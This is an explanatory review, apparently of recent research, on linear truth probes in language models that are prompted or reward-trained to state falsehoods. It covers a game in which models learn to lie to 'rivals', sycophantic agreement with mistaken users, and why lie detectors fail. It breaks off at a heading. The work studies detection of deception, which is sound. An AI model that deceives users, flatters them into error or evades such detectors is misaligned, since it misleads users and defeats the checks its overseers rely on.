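# Truth probes on language models that are trained or pressured to state falsehoods

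## What a truth probe is and how it is compared with what the model says

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal numbers as input and returns a score for whether a statement is true. The probe is linear, meaning its score is a weighted sum of those numbers, and fitting it means choosing the weights. Researchers build such probes because the text a model produces can contradict information inside the model. A chatbot that names Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked plainly may name Sydney when the user insists on it, when the prompt instructs it to lie, or after further training on wrong answers. In several experiments the probe still scores Canberra higher when this happens, while in others it scores Sydney higher, matching the chatbot's answer. Interpreting either result requires knowing how a probe works and what the experimenters compared it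 with.

### Layers, positions and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), represents each token as a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes each vector through a stack of layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) concentrates on the open model Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

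A layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. With $h_\ell$ for the vector that enters layer $\ell$, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, write the update as

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \text{Attn}(\text{LN}(h_\ell)), \qquad h_{\ell+1} = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(h'_\ell)).$$

Attn, or attention, brings in information from earlier positions in the text. MLP is a small network that works on one position at a time, and LN rescales the vector beforehand. The running total is called the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this idea. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

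A probe usually reads the residual stream at one layer and one position. The vector there depends only on the text up to that position, so experimenters tend to read at the end of a statement, often at its full stop, where the vector can carry information about the whole sentence.

### Fitting and scoring a probe

Experimenters start from a set of statements whose truth values are known, roughly half of them false. They run the model on each statement, record the vector at the chosen layer and position, and set some of the statements aside for testing. Most then subtract the average vector from each recorded vector, leaving only the differences between statements.

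The commonest way to fit the weights is logistic regression. It turns the weighted sum into a probability,

$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and searches for the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that make the average of $\log(1+e^{-y(w \cdot h + b)})$ over the fitting statements as small as possible, where $y$ is $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one. The signs are a convention. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses the same loss but gives falsehoods the label $+1$, so that a high score there means "false".

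The alternative needs no search at all. Take the mean vector of the true statements, subtract the mean vector of the false ones, and use the result as the weights:

$$w = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{j \in F} h_j .$$

The probe scores a new statement as $w \cdot h$. Under either method, $w$ is a direction in activation space, called the *truth direction*, and the score measures how far the statement's activation lies along it.

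To judge the probe, the experimenter scores the statements set aside, or better, statements on another topic or with another sentence structure. The usual measure is AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting one half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|T|\,|F|}\sum_{i \in T}\sum_{j \in F}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j]\Big).$$

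Suppose a probe gives six statements these (invented) scores:

| Statement | Truth value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Lyon is in France. | true | 2.1 |
| Seven is larger than four. | true | 0.9 |
| Two is larger than nine. | false | 0.5 |
| The Spanish word "gato" means "cat". | true | 0.3 |
| The Spanish word "perro" means "cheese". | false | −0.4 |
| Lima is in Norway. | false | −1.6 |

Three true and three false statements make nine true-false pairs. The true statement has the higher score in eight of them. The exception is the true statement about "gato", which scores 0.3 against 0.5 for the false statement "Two is larger than nine". The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

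AUROC depends on the direction of the scores. Reversing the sign of all six scores lowers it from 0.89 to 0.11, although they still carry the same information. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) stresses that reversing a score with AUROC $a$ gives $1-a$, so a value near zero is not evidence that the information has gone. AUROC does not depend on the cut-off between "true" and "false". Adding 10 to all six scores leaves it at 0.89, but a rule that calls every positive score "true" then gets three answers right instead of five.

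The choice of layer alone can produce such a reversal. Poulis and colleagues fitted probes on plain sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", and these separated true sentences from false ones nearly perfectly from layer 4 onwards. Between layers 4 and 10, the same probes ranked negated sentences ("The city of Paris is not in Australia") almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC close to 0. Probes fitted on the plain sentences worked on the negated ones only in the middle layers. The early-layer probes were presumably detecting some surface feature, such as whether the city and the country go together, which tracks truth only when the sentence isn't negated. The truth direction emerged in even later layers for arithmetic and counting tasks.

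### How researchers found that truth is linearly readable

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no truth labels. It writes out a yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", so exactly one of the two texts is true. The method records the model's vector for each text, then subtracts the mean of the "Yes" group from every "Yes" vector and the mean of the "No" group from every "No" vector, because otherwise a probe could simply detect which word came last. It then looks for a linear probe whose outputs $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the two texts minimise $[p^+ - (1-p^-)]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$. The first term pushes the two probabilities to sum to one, and the second penalises the trivial solution of 0.5 for both. To answer a new question, the method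 averages $p^+$ and $1-p^-$. The procedure doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported results for the better of the two readings.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by opening the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is an early but weak version of the comparison that later experiments make. Burns and colleagues noted that a prefix of *correctly* answered questions had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unfamiliar prompt and not from imitating the errors. CCS also lost about as much accuracy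 as the answers did when they read the vectors from the part of the network that produces the output.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, trained a supervised classifier on five of the topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b. Asking OPT-6.7b directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt, gave about 54%. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it is not a truth probe in the strict linear sense. It was less accurate on sentences that OPT-6.7b had written, scoring between 56% and 64% depending on the layer, and Levinstein and Herrmann later found that it failed on sentences containing "not".

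In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used linear probes and deliberately simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish vocabulary. They chose where to probe by *activation patching*, which means running the model on one text, storing its activations, and copying them one at a time into a run on another text to see which copies change the answer. One text asked the model to judge "The city of Toronto is in Canada", and the other "The city of Chicago is in Canada". In LLaMA-2-13B, copying activations from the Toronto run affected the answer at three places: over the city's name, over the end of the statement, and at the very end of the prompt. At the end of the prompt, they applied the model's output matrix directly to the intermediate activations, and words such as "true" and "TRUE" ranked highest. This method, called the *logit lens*, treats a middle layer as if it were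 the last to show which answer ranks highest at that depth. Marks and Tegmark fitted their probes to the activations over the end of the statement, which were the candidates for a representation of truth.

In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes fitted only on comparisons between numbers classified Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy. A probe that had merely learned which text is probable could not account for the whole pattern, because in some of the datasets true sentences were the improbable ones. (After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's favourite country is France.)

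They then tested whether the direction affects the model's verdicts. They gave the model two labelled examples and a new Spanish vocabulary statement, asked for TRUE or FALSE, and added the truth direction to the activations over the end of the statement, or subtracted it. An effect of 0 means the model's verdict did not change, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labelled true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, with probes fitted on plain and negated city sentences, the difference-of-means direction scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for the reverse. The logistic regression direction scored 0.33 and 0.52, although both probes classified the statements about equally well.

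Truth is *decodable* wherever a probe can recover it from the activations, but a direction that decodes truth very well can have little effect on what the model does. Even the strong result has more than one possible explanation, because a direction fitted on random text to separate probable from improbable endings, with no true or false statements involved, had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 on the same model.

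*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a network trained to predict text may encode truth because false statements tend to occur together. In a corpus of annotated news articles, two statements from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that registers one falsehood can therefore better predict the next, and a one-layer transformer trained on artificial data with this property developed a linear separation between true and false statements. On this account, the encoded feature is closer to agreement with what usually appears in the training text than to truth in any richer sense.

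### From the probe to the comparison

To compare a probe with a model's answers, researchers first establish that the model knows the right answer, then get it to state a wrong one, and then read the probe.

The first step is to check that the model knows the correct answer, because a false answer may be an ordinary mistake. If the model never had the information, the probe can't find it. Researchers judge what the model knows from its behaviour. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when it is not pressured to deceive. They ask each question neutrally three times and, for yes-no questions, add two indirect questions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) samples five answers from the model in its normal assistant role and drops every question on which those answers disagree with the facts. These checks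 are sensible but not conclusive, because different internal states could produce the same behaviour, as *Did you lie?* (2026) points out.

In the second step, the pressure has to change the model's answer without changing the evidence. A prompt that announces new research findings might persuade the model, in which case its new answer would not be a lie. Ren and colleagues exclude such prompts for this reason. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ask the model a science question on its own, then ask it again after a short biography of a user who has a relevant degree and favours a particular option. They keep the cases where the model switches to the user's answer and pair them with cases where it keeps its original answer. When training rather than a prompt produces the falsehood, researchers have to check what the model knows by testing it before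 that training, or in contexts where it still answers correctly.

If the model now answers "Sydney" but the probe still ranks Canberra as the truth, the correct answer is still decodable. The score does not show whether the model still believes that answer in any sense, or uses it. If the probe ranks Sydney higher, the result is harder to interpret. The pressure may have changed the representation, or the truth direction may not carry over to the new kind of prompt. Or the probe may have been detecting the model's upcoming answer from the start, which is possible if the truth and the model's answer always matched in the data used to fit the probe.

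### Truth, lying and sycophancy are different targets

Researchers fit linear probes to several things that sound alike. A truth probe concerns a statement and the world. A lie detector concerns a statement and the model's belief: for Ren and colleagues, lying means stating something other than what one believes, with the intent that the listener accept it. Sycophancy brings in the user. Vennemeyer and colleagues count an answer as sycophantic agreement when it repeats a user's claim, the claim is wrong, and the model gives the right answer under a neutral prompt. The labels separate in cases like these:

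| Case | Statement | Lying? | Sycophantic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model believes Canberra; user insists on Sydney; model agrees | false | yes | yes |
| Model believes Canberra; prompt orders a lie; model answers Sydney | false | yes | no |
| Model believes Sydney and answers Sydney | false | no | no |
| Model believes Sydney; prompt orders a lie; model answers Canberra | true | yes | no |
| Model believes Canberra; user claims Canberra; model agrees | true | no | no |

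The first row is a lie only if one grants the model the necessary intent, which is easier to stipulate than to show.

The distinctions have counterparts inside the models. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that a linear direction in the middle layers of Qwen3-30B separated sycophantic from genuine agreement with an AUROC above 0.97, although the model repeats the user's claim in both cases. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect sycophancy in Gemma-3-4B and compared them with an earlier truthful direction. The average cosine similarity was −0.22, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 unrelated ones. Pushing the model along the truthful direction made its answers more accurate but did not stop it from giving way when a user expressed doubt. Ying and colleagues tested probes that worked across five kinds of truth,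 from definitions to fiction, on sycophantic lies in Llama-3.3-70B, and the AUROC was about 0.55. So a probe's success or failure at catching lies does not by itself show whether the model represents the truth.

Some truth probes score a sentence already in the text. Others, like those of Jayabahu, read the last position before the model answers and predict which answer is correct. If a probe of the second kind predicts "Canberra" as Australia's capital just before the model outputs "Sydney", its prediction is correct, but it has not scored the word "Sydney".

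When experimenters change the prompt or the model, they can reuse the old probe or fit a new one. A *frozen* probe is fitted once and applied unchanged to the new condition. It tests whether the old truth direction still works there, and it may stop working if training moves the representation. A *refitted* probe is fitted to activations from the new condition and tests whether any linear direction separates true from false. It can succeed where the frozen probe fails, but two refitted probes may differ even if the model's representation has not changed. Many of the training experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices alongside them, so the experimenter can run the same statements with and without the added matrices and compare the probe's scores.

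## Whether a probe reads the truth or the answer the model is about to give

Experimenters often fit a truth probe on a model's truthful answers and then apply it where the model states falsehoods. A developer worried about deception usually has many honest answers to fit on and few confirmed lies. When a model answers truthfully, the true answer and the answer it is about to give are the same. A probe that has learned only to predict the model's answer will therefore separate the fitting examples as well as one that has learned the truth, and more examples of the same kind won't distinguish the two probes. This problem is called *label ambiguity*. Jayabahu calls its complete form, in which the two labels agree on every fitting example, *perfect aliasing*.

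### Why the two readings predict opposite scores

Suppose a prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival.

| Listener | Secret bit | Answer the model should give | Score if the probe reads the truth | Score if the probe reads the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ally | 1 | 1 | high | high |
| ally | 0 | 0 | low | low |
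| rival | 1 | 0 | high | low |
| rival | 0 | 1 | low | high |

In conversations with allies, the truth and the answer the model is about to give have the same labels, so a probe fitted to predict either one has the same weights. The two interpretations of the probe differ only in conversations with rivals, where they predict opposite readings.

The disagreement is exact. Draw one rival conversation in which the bit is 1 and another in which it is 0, and call their probe scores $s_1$ and $s_0$. As a detector of the truth, the probe has

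$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} = P(s_1 > s_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_1 = s_0).$$

With a rival, a bit of 1 calls for the answer 0. Grading the same scores as predictions of the answer therefore swaps the two groups:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{answer}} = P(s_0 > s_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_1 = s_0).$$

Adding the two gives $P(s_1 > s_0) + P(s_0 > s_1) + P(s_1 = s_0) = 1$, so a probe that scores 0.02 as a truth detector scores 0.98 as a detector of the prescribed answer. This holds for any model and any probe, provided there are only two possible answers. Jayabahu checked it at 751 combinations of model and layer and found only rounding error, which confirms that the code works but provides no evidence about the models.

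A probe that reads the answer the model is about to give would thus score far below chance. Mallen and colleagues noticed the same ambiguity in 2024, in models fine-tuned to answer falsely in some contexts. Jayabahu contributes a setting in which the labels for truth and for the model's answer can be separated.

### Models rewarded or instructed to deceive

In Jayabahu's experiments, the system prompt gives the bit in a sentence such as "The access flag is currently set to 1." A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. If the model replied with the digit, a probe could succeed by predicting the next token. The user therefore also supplies a code for the answer, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and the letters and their meanings change between conversations.

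Some models learned to deceive through LoRA training with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes rewarded answers more likely. The reward was +1 for a truthful answer to an ally and −1 for a false one. For answers to a rival, it was +1.5 for a false answer and −2 for a truthful one. Other models had no such training, only a system prompt with instructions to lie to rivals.

Jayabahu collected 1,000 conversations per run, held out 30%, and fitted logistic regression probes at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer. One probe was trained on only the ally conversations, about 350, and the other on all 700 ally and rival conversations, with the true bit as the label. Jayabahu tested both on the same held-out rival conversations, about 150 per run. The table gives the results at the final layer.

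| Model | False answers to rivals | AUROC for truth, probe fitted on allies | AUROC for truth, probe fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, larger training steps and batches | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded, corrected rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
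| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, same answer to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation ranks the rewarded Gemma's activations perfectly, so the ally-fitted probe's reversed score does not show that training reversed the model's representation of the bit. The reversal also appears only late in the network. In one of the three Gemma runs, the ally-fitted probe's score had fallen to 0.354 at layer 26, and it was 0.008 at layer 27 and 0.000 from layer 29 to the last layer, 42. In the other two runs, the probe's reading was still intact at layer 16. The late layers are closest to the output, so it is unsurprising that the forthcoming answer should dominate there.

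The probe fitted on both contexts is not just the ally-fitted probe with its sign reversed. The cosine similarity between the two directions would then be −1, but Jayabahu measured 0.53 to 0.59 at the final layer in four reward-trained models. The probe also couldn't succeed by combining the prescribed answer with the listener's identity. The bit equals the prescribed answer when the listener is an ally and is the opposite when the listener is a rival, and no weighted sum of answer and listener reproduces that pattern.

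The last two models in the table told allies the truth but gave every rival the same answer, which is false about half the time because the bit is random. The prescribed answer to rivals was still the opposite of the truth, so a probe that followed it would have scored near 0. The ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. A probe fitted on honest conversations may well track the truth, but the experimenter can't tell from the fitting data whether it does. These two models also show how a single deception rate can mislead, since a model with a rate near 50% looks like a half-trained deceiver until the rate is split by the true bit. The reward scheme may have contributed to such failures, because a model that lies to everyone earns an average of +0.25 per conversation. Only Gemma learned to deceive rivals selectively under the unmodified training recipe, and Qwen2.5-14B did so once Jayabahu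 made lying to everyone unprofitable.

Refitting a probe can produce an apparent reversal even when the model isn't trained. Jayabahu kept Llama-3.1-8B's weights fixed and gave it 15 different instructions about rivals, ranging from a hint that revealing the value might be unwise to a demand to lie every time. The model answered with the digit itself. Probes refitted on each prompt's ally conversations scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival conversations. A probe fitted once on a reference prompt and then frozen scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14 prompts. On the most insistent prompt, both probes classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, but on the same rival conversations the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. Comparing only the refitted scores would therefore exaggerate the change in the model's representation, because much of the change was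 in the probe.

Probes meant to detect lying directly have a related problem. Researchers often fit them by telling a model to be honest in half the cases and to lie in the other half, with the instruction as the label. But a model doesn't always obey. If it lies at rate $d_h$ under the honest instruction and $d_d$ under the deceptive one, the labels "told to lie" and "lied" agree on a fraction

$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-d_h) + d_d\big]$$

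of the cases that call for a lie. For Llama-3.1-8B these rates were 11.8% and 68.8%, so $\gamma$ was 0.785 and some cases remained that could separate the labels. Gemma-2-9B obeyed perfectly, which left none. Jayabahu also inserted ready-made responses that named no value and so contained no lie. Probes could still detect which instruction the model had received, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.95 on conversations and wordings held out from fitting.

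### When the model has to work out the bit

The main weakness of the perfect scores is that the prompt states the bit, so a probe at the end of the prompt may be reading a copy of that digit carried forward by the network. To test this, Jayabahu wrote prompts from which the model must infer the bit. In one, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q, so here it is 0. Other prompts reverse the rule or swap the quantities.

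In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the probe fitted on allies and rivals stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a probe could read a stated bit by layer 4. The delay is evidence against simple copying. A probe fitted on two of the four prompt templates also recovered the bit on the other two without refitting, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28 onwards. However, a probe fitted on the *stated*-bit game and then frozen transferred badly to the inference task. On the reward-trained Gemma it fell as low as 0.282, although a probe refitted on the inference task reached 1.000.

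No model deceived reliably in this version. Gemma lied to rivals in 54.5% of conversations and gave allies the right answer in 73.3%. For Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 63.9% and 86.3%. Three attempts to use reward to train models to deceive about a bit they had to infer all failed. The ally-fitted probes fell below chance, to 0.374 in Gemma and 0.285 in Qwen, but these scores are still far above 0.006. A reliable reward-trained deceiver and an almost perfectly reversed probe were therefore found together only when the model could read the fact in its prompt.

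The probe fitted on both contexts had about twice as many examples, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The remedy also needs labelled lies, which nobody has for a model that hasn't yet been caught lying. All the main experiments use one game with one-token answers. Jayabahu does not claim that label ambiguity explains the below-chance scores other researchers have reported.

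Some of Jayabahu's own hypotheses failed too, including the idea that learned deception hides the truth in a way that ordered deception doesn't. In eight pairs of Gemma and Qwen models matched for perfect play, the ally-fitted probe scored 0.000 on both the reward-trained model and the one instructed to lie. Three tokens earlier in the prompt, the reward-trained models were slightly less reversed than the instructed ones. The probe's scores on Llama-3.1-8B had suggested that the two kinds of deception differ, since it scored 0.000 after reward training but at least 0.985 when the model was only instructed to lie. But the instructed Llama model was a much less reliable player, lying to only 73.5% of rivals and answering only 90.2% of allies correctly.

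The deception rate doesn't predict the probe's score either. An instructed Mistral-7B lied to every rival and its probe scored 0.970, but it answered allies truthfully only 53% of the time. Among models that were truthful to at least 98% of allies and lied to at least 99% of rivals, every final-layer score was 0.056 or lower. In three training runs of Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's score stayed at 1.000 until the model was lying to more than 90% of rivals, then fell sharply. The bit remained decodable from the middle layers throughout.

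### The model's own judgement as another candidate

Whether an answer is true can also coincide with whether the model would call it true if asked to check its work. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected cases where the two differ. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered each question eight times. The questions covered mathematics and film actors. When a model gave both correct and wrong answers to a question, Lu kept one of each and asked the model, in a separate turn, whether it believed the answer. Lu counted only judgements in which the model gave yes or no a probability of at least 70%. The probes read the last token of the answer, before the model had seen the follow-up question.

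A probe that tracks correctness, rather than the model's own judgement, should rank correct answers that the model rejects above wrong answers that it endorses. Lu took the difference between the mean activations of correct and wrong answers in one subject and applied it to the other. It ranked the wrong, endorsed answers higher in all eight combinations of model and direction of transfer, with AUROCs between 0.567 and 0.874. Lu then estimated separate directions for correctness and self-judgement. In all eight cases, the self-judgement direction predicted the model's verdicts on the other subject (0.572 to 0.928), while the correctness direction scored below chance (0.167 to 0.441). The pattern remained after Lu removed the part of the scores that the answer's probability and length could explain.

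Such a probe may still help catch lies, because lying means saying what one believes is false, whether or not it is. But a high score wouldn't mean that a statement is true, since the probe would also give a high score to a mistake that the model sincerely endorses. Lu selected the conflict cases deliberately, so the experiment doesn't measure how often they arise. The follow-up question also can't distinguish whether the model judges its answer to be correct or just tends to stand by it.

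### Whether the probe works out the answer itself

If a model's activations contain the information needed to solve a problem, a probe might compute an answer that the model never did. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested for this with sums such as "327+471". They fitted probes at the equals sign in Gemma 2 2B to predict the first digit of the correct total, using 800 sums balanced between right and wrong outputs. In the deep layers, several types of probe were right more than 90% of the time, about as often as similar probes predicted the model's actual output. A probe that arranged the ten digits in a circle did well, but one that put them along a single line did poorly.

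The control was to probe for the two numbers being added. Small neural network probes recovered their individual digits with 88% to 100% accuracy as early as layer 5, but recovered the total only much deeper in the network. If the probes were doing the addition themselves, they should have been able to do it at layer 5. Sun and colleagues conclude that the probes probably sharpen partial, noisy information about the total that the model fails to turn into a correct output.

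Jayabahu's inferred-bit prompts allow a stricter version of the same check. The bit depends on which queue is longer and on the direction of the rule, and a weighted sum of those two facts can't produce it. At layers 8 and 16 of Gemma-2-9B, probes read each fact perfectly, but probes for the bit scored at chance. When Jayabahu fixed the rule's direction, the bit depended only on which queue was longer, and a probe could read it by layer 8. That probe scored 0.000 at layers 16 and 20 when the rule was reversed. Without both directions in the fitting data, a probe that read only which queue was longer would have seemed to read the bit.

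A cruder control is to refit the probes on a model with random weights. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, using Llama-3.1-8B and four kinds of probe on statements about animals. The AUROCs were 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 with the trained weights. This rules out the possibility that the probes extract truth from the wording alone, but they could still be assembling the answer from features the model learned. The two experiments above are better tests of that.

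### Labelled examples, plausible text and common belief

A probe also has the advantage of being trained on hundreds or thousands of labelled answers. In early work, researchers compared such probes with models that answered without any examples, and took the probe's higher accuracy as a sign that the model knew more than it said. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. On CREAK, a set of true and false claims, GPT-J's own answers were right 50.4% of the time and the probe's 71.0%. On the yes-no questions of BoolQ, the gap was under one percentage point.

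Much of the probe's advantage came from calibration, meaning that its confidence matched how often it was right. CREAK was the only dataset on which Liu and colleagues found many cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong. When they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correctly answered questions, the tuned model beat the probe by 6.9 points on science questions and 4.0 on CREAK, but lost by 1.7 on BoolQ. So the fair comparison is between a probe and a model that has had similar training. The objection is weaker for experiments on pressured models, because the same model gives the right answer before the pressure begins, so the labels can't be the only source of the knowledge.

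A probe may instead detect text to which the model assigns high probability. Researchers can control for this by testing the probe on sentences for which being true does not go with being probable, such as Marks and Tegmark's negated sentences. In LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between truth and probability was +0.85 for plain sentences about cities, but −0.63 for the negated versions and −0.89 for negated sentences about Spanish translations. Probes trained only to separate probable from improbable endings did worse than chance at identifying true sentences in the datasets where this correlation was negative.

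It is harder to rule out that a probe detects common belief instead of truth. Marks and Tegmark used simple, uncontroversial statements, and they accept that their probes might detect what people commonly believe or can verify. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that would fit the same data, including "true and socially acceptable to assert" and "true or asserted in textbooks". *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) adds that a probe might track what a person mentioned in the text would believe. Researchers can control for common belief by testing probes on popular misconceptions that the model answers correctly. But they can only use statements whose truth value they are sure of, and those tend to be covered in textbooks, so the test may not separate truth from what textbooks assert.

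*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares falsehoods that people of a past era believed with falsehoods they did not. The direction separating the two was almost at right angles to the truth probe's, so a truth probe isn't simply measuring whether *someone* would endorse a claim. Its scores on plausible falsehoods like these could still reflect coherence or likelihood.

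### Negation, layers and prompts

Negation creates another label ambiguity, because a probe that detects only whether a city and a country go together works on plain statements but fails on those containing "not". Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers on LLaMA-30b, and five out of six did worse than chance on negated statements. The classifiers still performed poorly when the training data also included the plain versions of the test sentences and 550 negated statements on another topic. CCS, which needs no labels, reached only 50% to 57% accuracy on pairs of plain and negated sentences, although it satisfied its own consistency conditions.

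Bao and colleagues replied that the model was the cause of the failure. They fitted probes on plain statements about six topics in eight Llama models and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but worked on four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in the instruction-tuned 70B model. These counts generously treat any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, but the probes clearly generalized better in stronger models. The choice of probe made little difference in those models.

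The choice of layer also matters. Following Bürger and colleagues' 2024 method, Poulis and colleagues split the variation between true and false sentences into a part that reverses under negation and a general part that doesn't. In Llama-3.1-8B, the part that reverses accounted for about 0.38 of the variance at layer 7, compared with 0.10 for the general part. The two were equal at layer 12, and the general part was larger in the middle layers. This explains why the early-layer probes ranked negated sentences backwards. It probably doesn't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, since they probed the last layer and two others near it. The age of their model seems a better explanation.

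The remedy is to fit the probe on plain and negated sentences together and to report results for every layer. Like Jayabahu's remedy of fitting on allies and rivals, it is limited because each new kind of sentence can expose another coincidence. Poulis and colleagues found that putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the fitted direction nearly perpendicular, at some layers, to the one fitted without the question. They also fitted a probe on claims about how many of two cities lie in a given country. It scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe fitted on the longer lists scored 0.82. A low score on a new task may therefore mean only that the task differs from the probe's training data, which refitting the probe on that task would test.

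### Decodable, used and believed

If a probe passes all these controls, the truth is *decodable* from the activations. To find out whether the model *uses* what the probe reads, an experimenter has to change the activations and see what effect this has.

Jayabahu added each fitted direction to the residual stream and counted how many answers to rivals became truthful. In the rewarded Gemma-2-9B, the direction fitted on both contexts changed at most 2 answers in 1,000, even when the added vector was 1.35 times as long as a typical activation. In the instructed Gemma, in conversations where the bit was 1, the share of truthful answers ranged only from 37% to 52% when Jayabahu pushed along the same direction at layer 32, but from 16% to 93% with the ally-fitted direction. The probe that read the truth better therefore had less influence on behaviour. Even the strong effect is ambiguous, because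 Jayabahu pushed the same way in every conversation. A push towards the answer "1" makes the model more truthful whenever the bit is 1, even if it doesn't affect any representation of truth.

Jayabahu deleted a direction in the rewarded Gemma, and the model's behaviour stayed the same. But a newly fitted probe could still recover the bit perfectly, so the deletion had not removed the information, and the result doesn't show whether the model uses it. Activation patching had a different problem, which is that it changed too much. Copying the whole activation vector from an ally conversation into a rival conversation flipped at least 99% of the rewarded Llama's answers, which shows that something at that position matters. But the copied vector carries the listener's identity and the prescribed answer as well as the bit. A convincing test would have to change only the bit and verify that nothing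 else had changed.

Saying that a probe reads a model's *beliefs* requires still more. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe's output of 0.9 isn't the model's degree of confidence. Fitting penalises only the probe, not the model, for poor probabilities. CCS also pushes its outputs towards 0 and 1 regardless of the model's own uncertainty. We can check people's beliefs against their actions, such as what they do with their money, but a language model that only produces text provides much less evidence of that kind.

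*Did you lie?* reports an attempt to supply such evidence using 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. These beliefs appear in the models' written reasoning and carry over to tasks outside the training set. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities improved with model capability when a prompt told the model to lie, but all of them did much worse on the 13 trained models. A judge that read the written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers), though it had an advantage because the experiment had selected beliefs that show up in the reasoning.

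## Probe readings when a model agrees with a mistaken user or group

A model that knows the right answer may still give a false one if someone in the prompt asserts it. The assertion doesn't change the model's weights, and the experimenter can delete it to check what the model knows. For example, a user might claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model might agree. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) distinguishes two hypotheses about why this happens. Under *blind agreement*, the model has learned to please users and doesn't distinguish their mistakes from their correct claims. Under *registered-but-overridden*, the model detects the mistake with the same components that respond to any false statement, but later components produce agreement anyway.

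Truth probes have produced evidence for both hypotheses. They seem suited to deciding between the two because a probe should detect the error if the model registers it and miss it if the model doesn't. Some results also suggest a third possibility, that the user's claim may influence the model before it has settled on an answer, in which case there is no earlier answer to override.

### Heads that respond to false statements and to mistaken users

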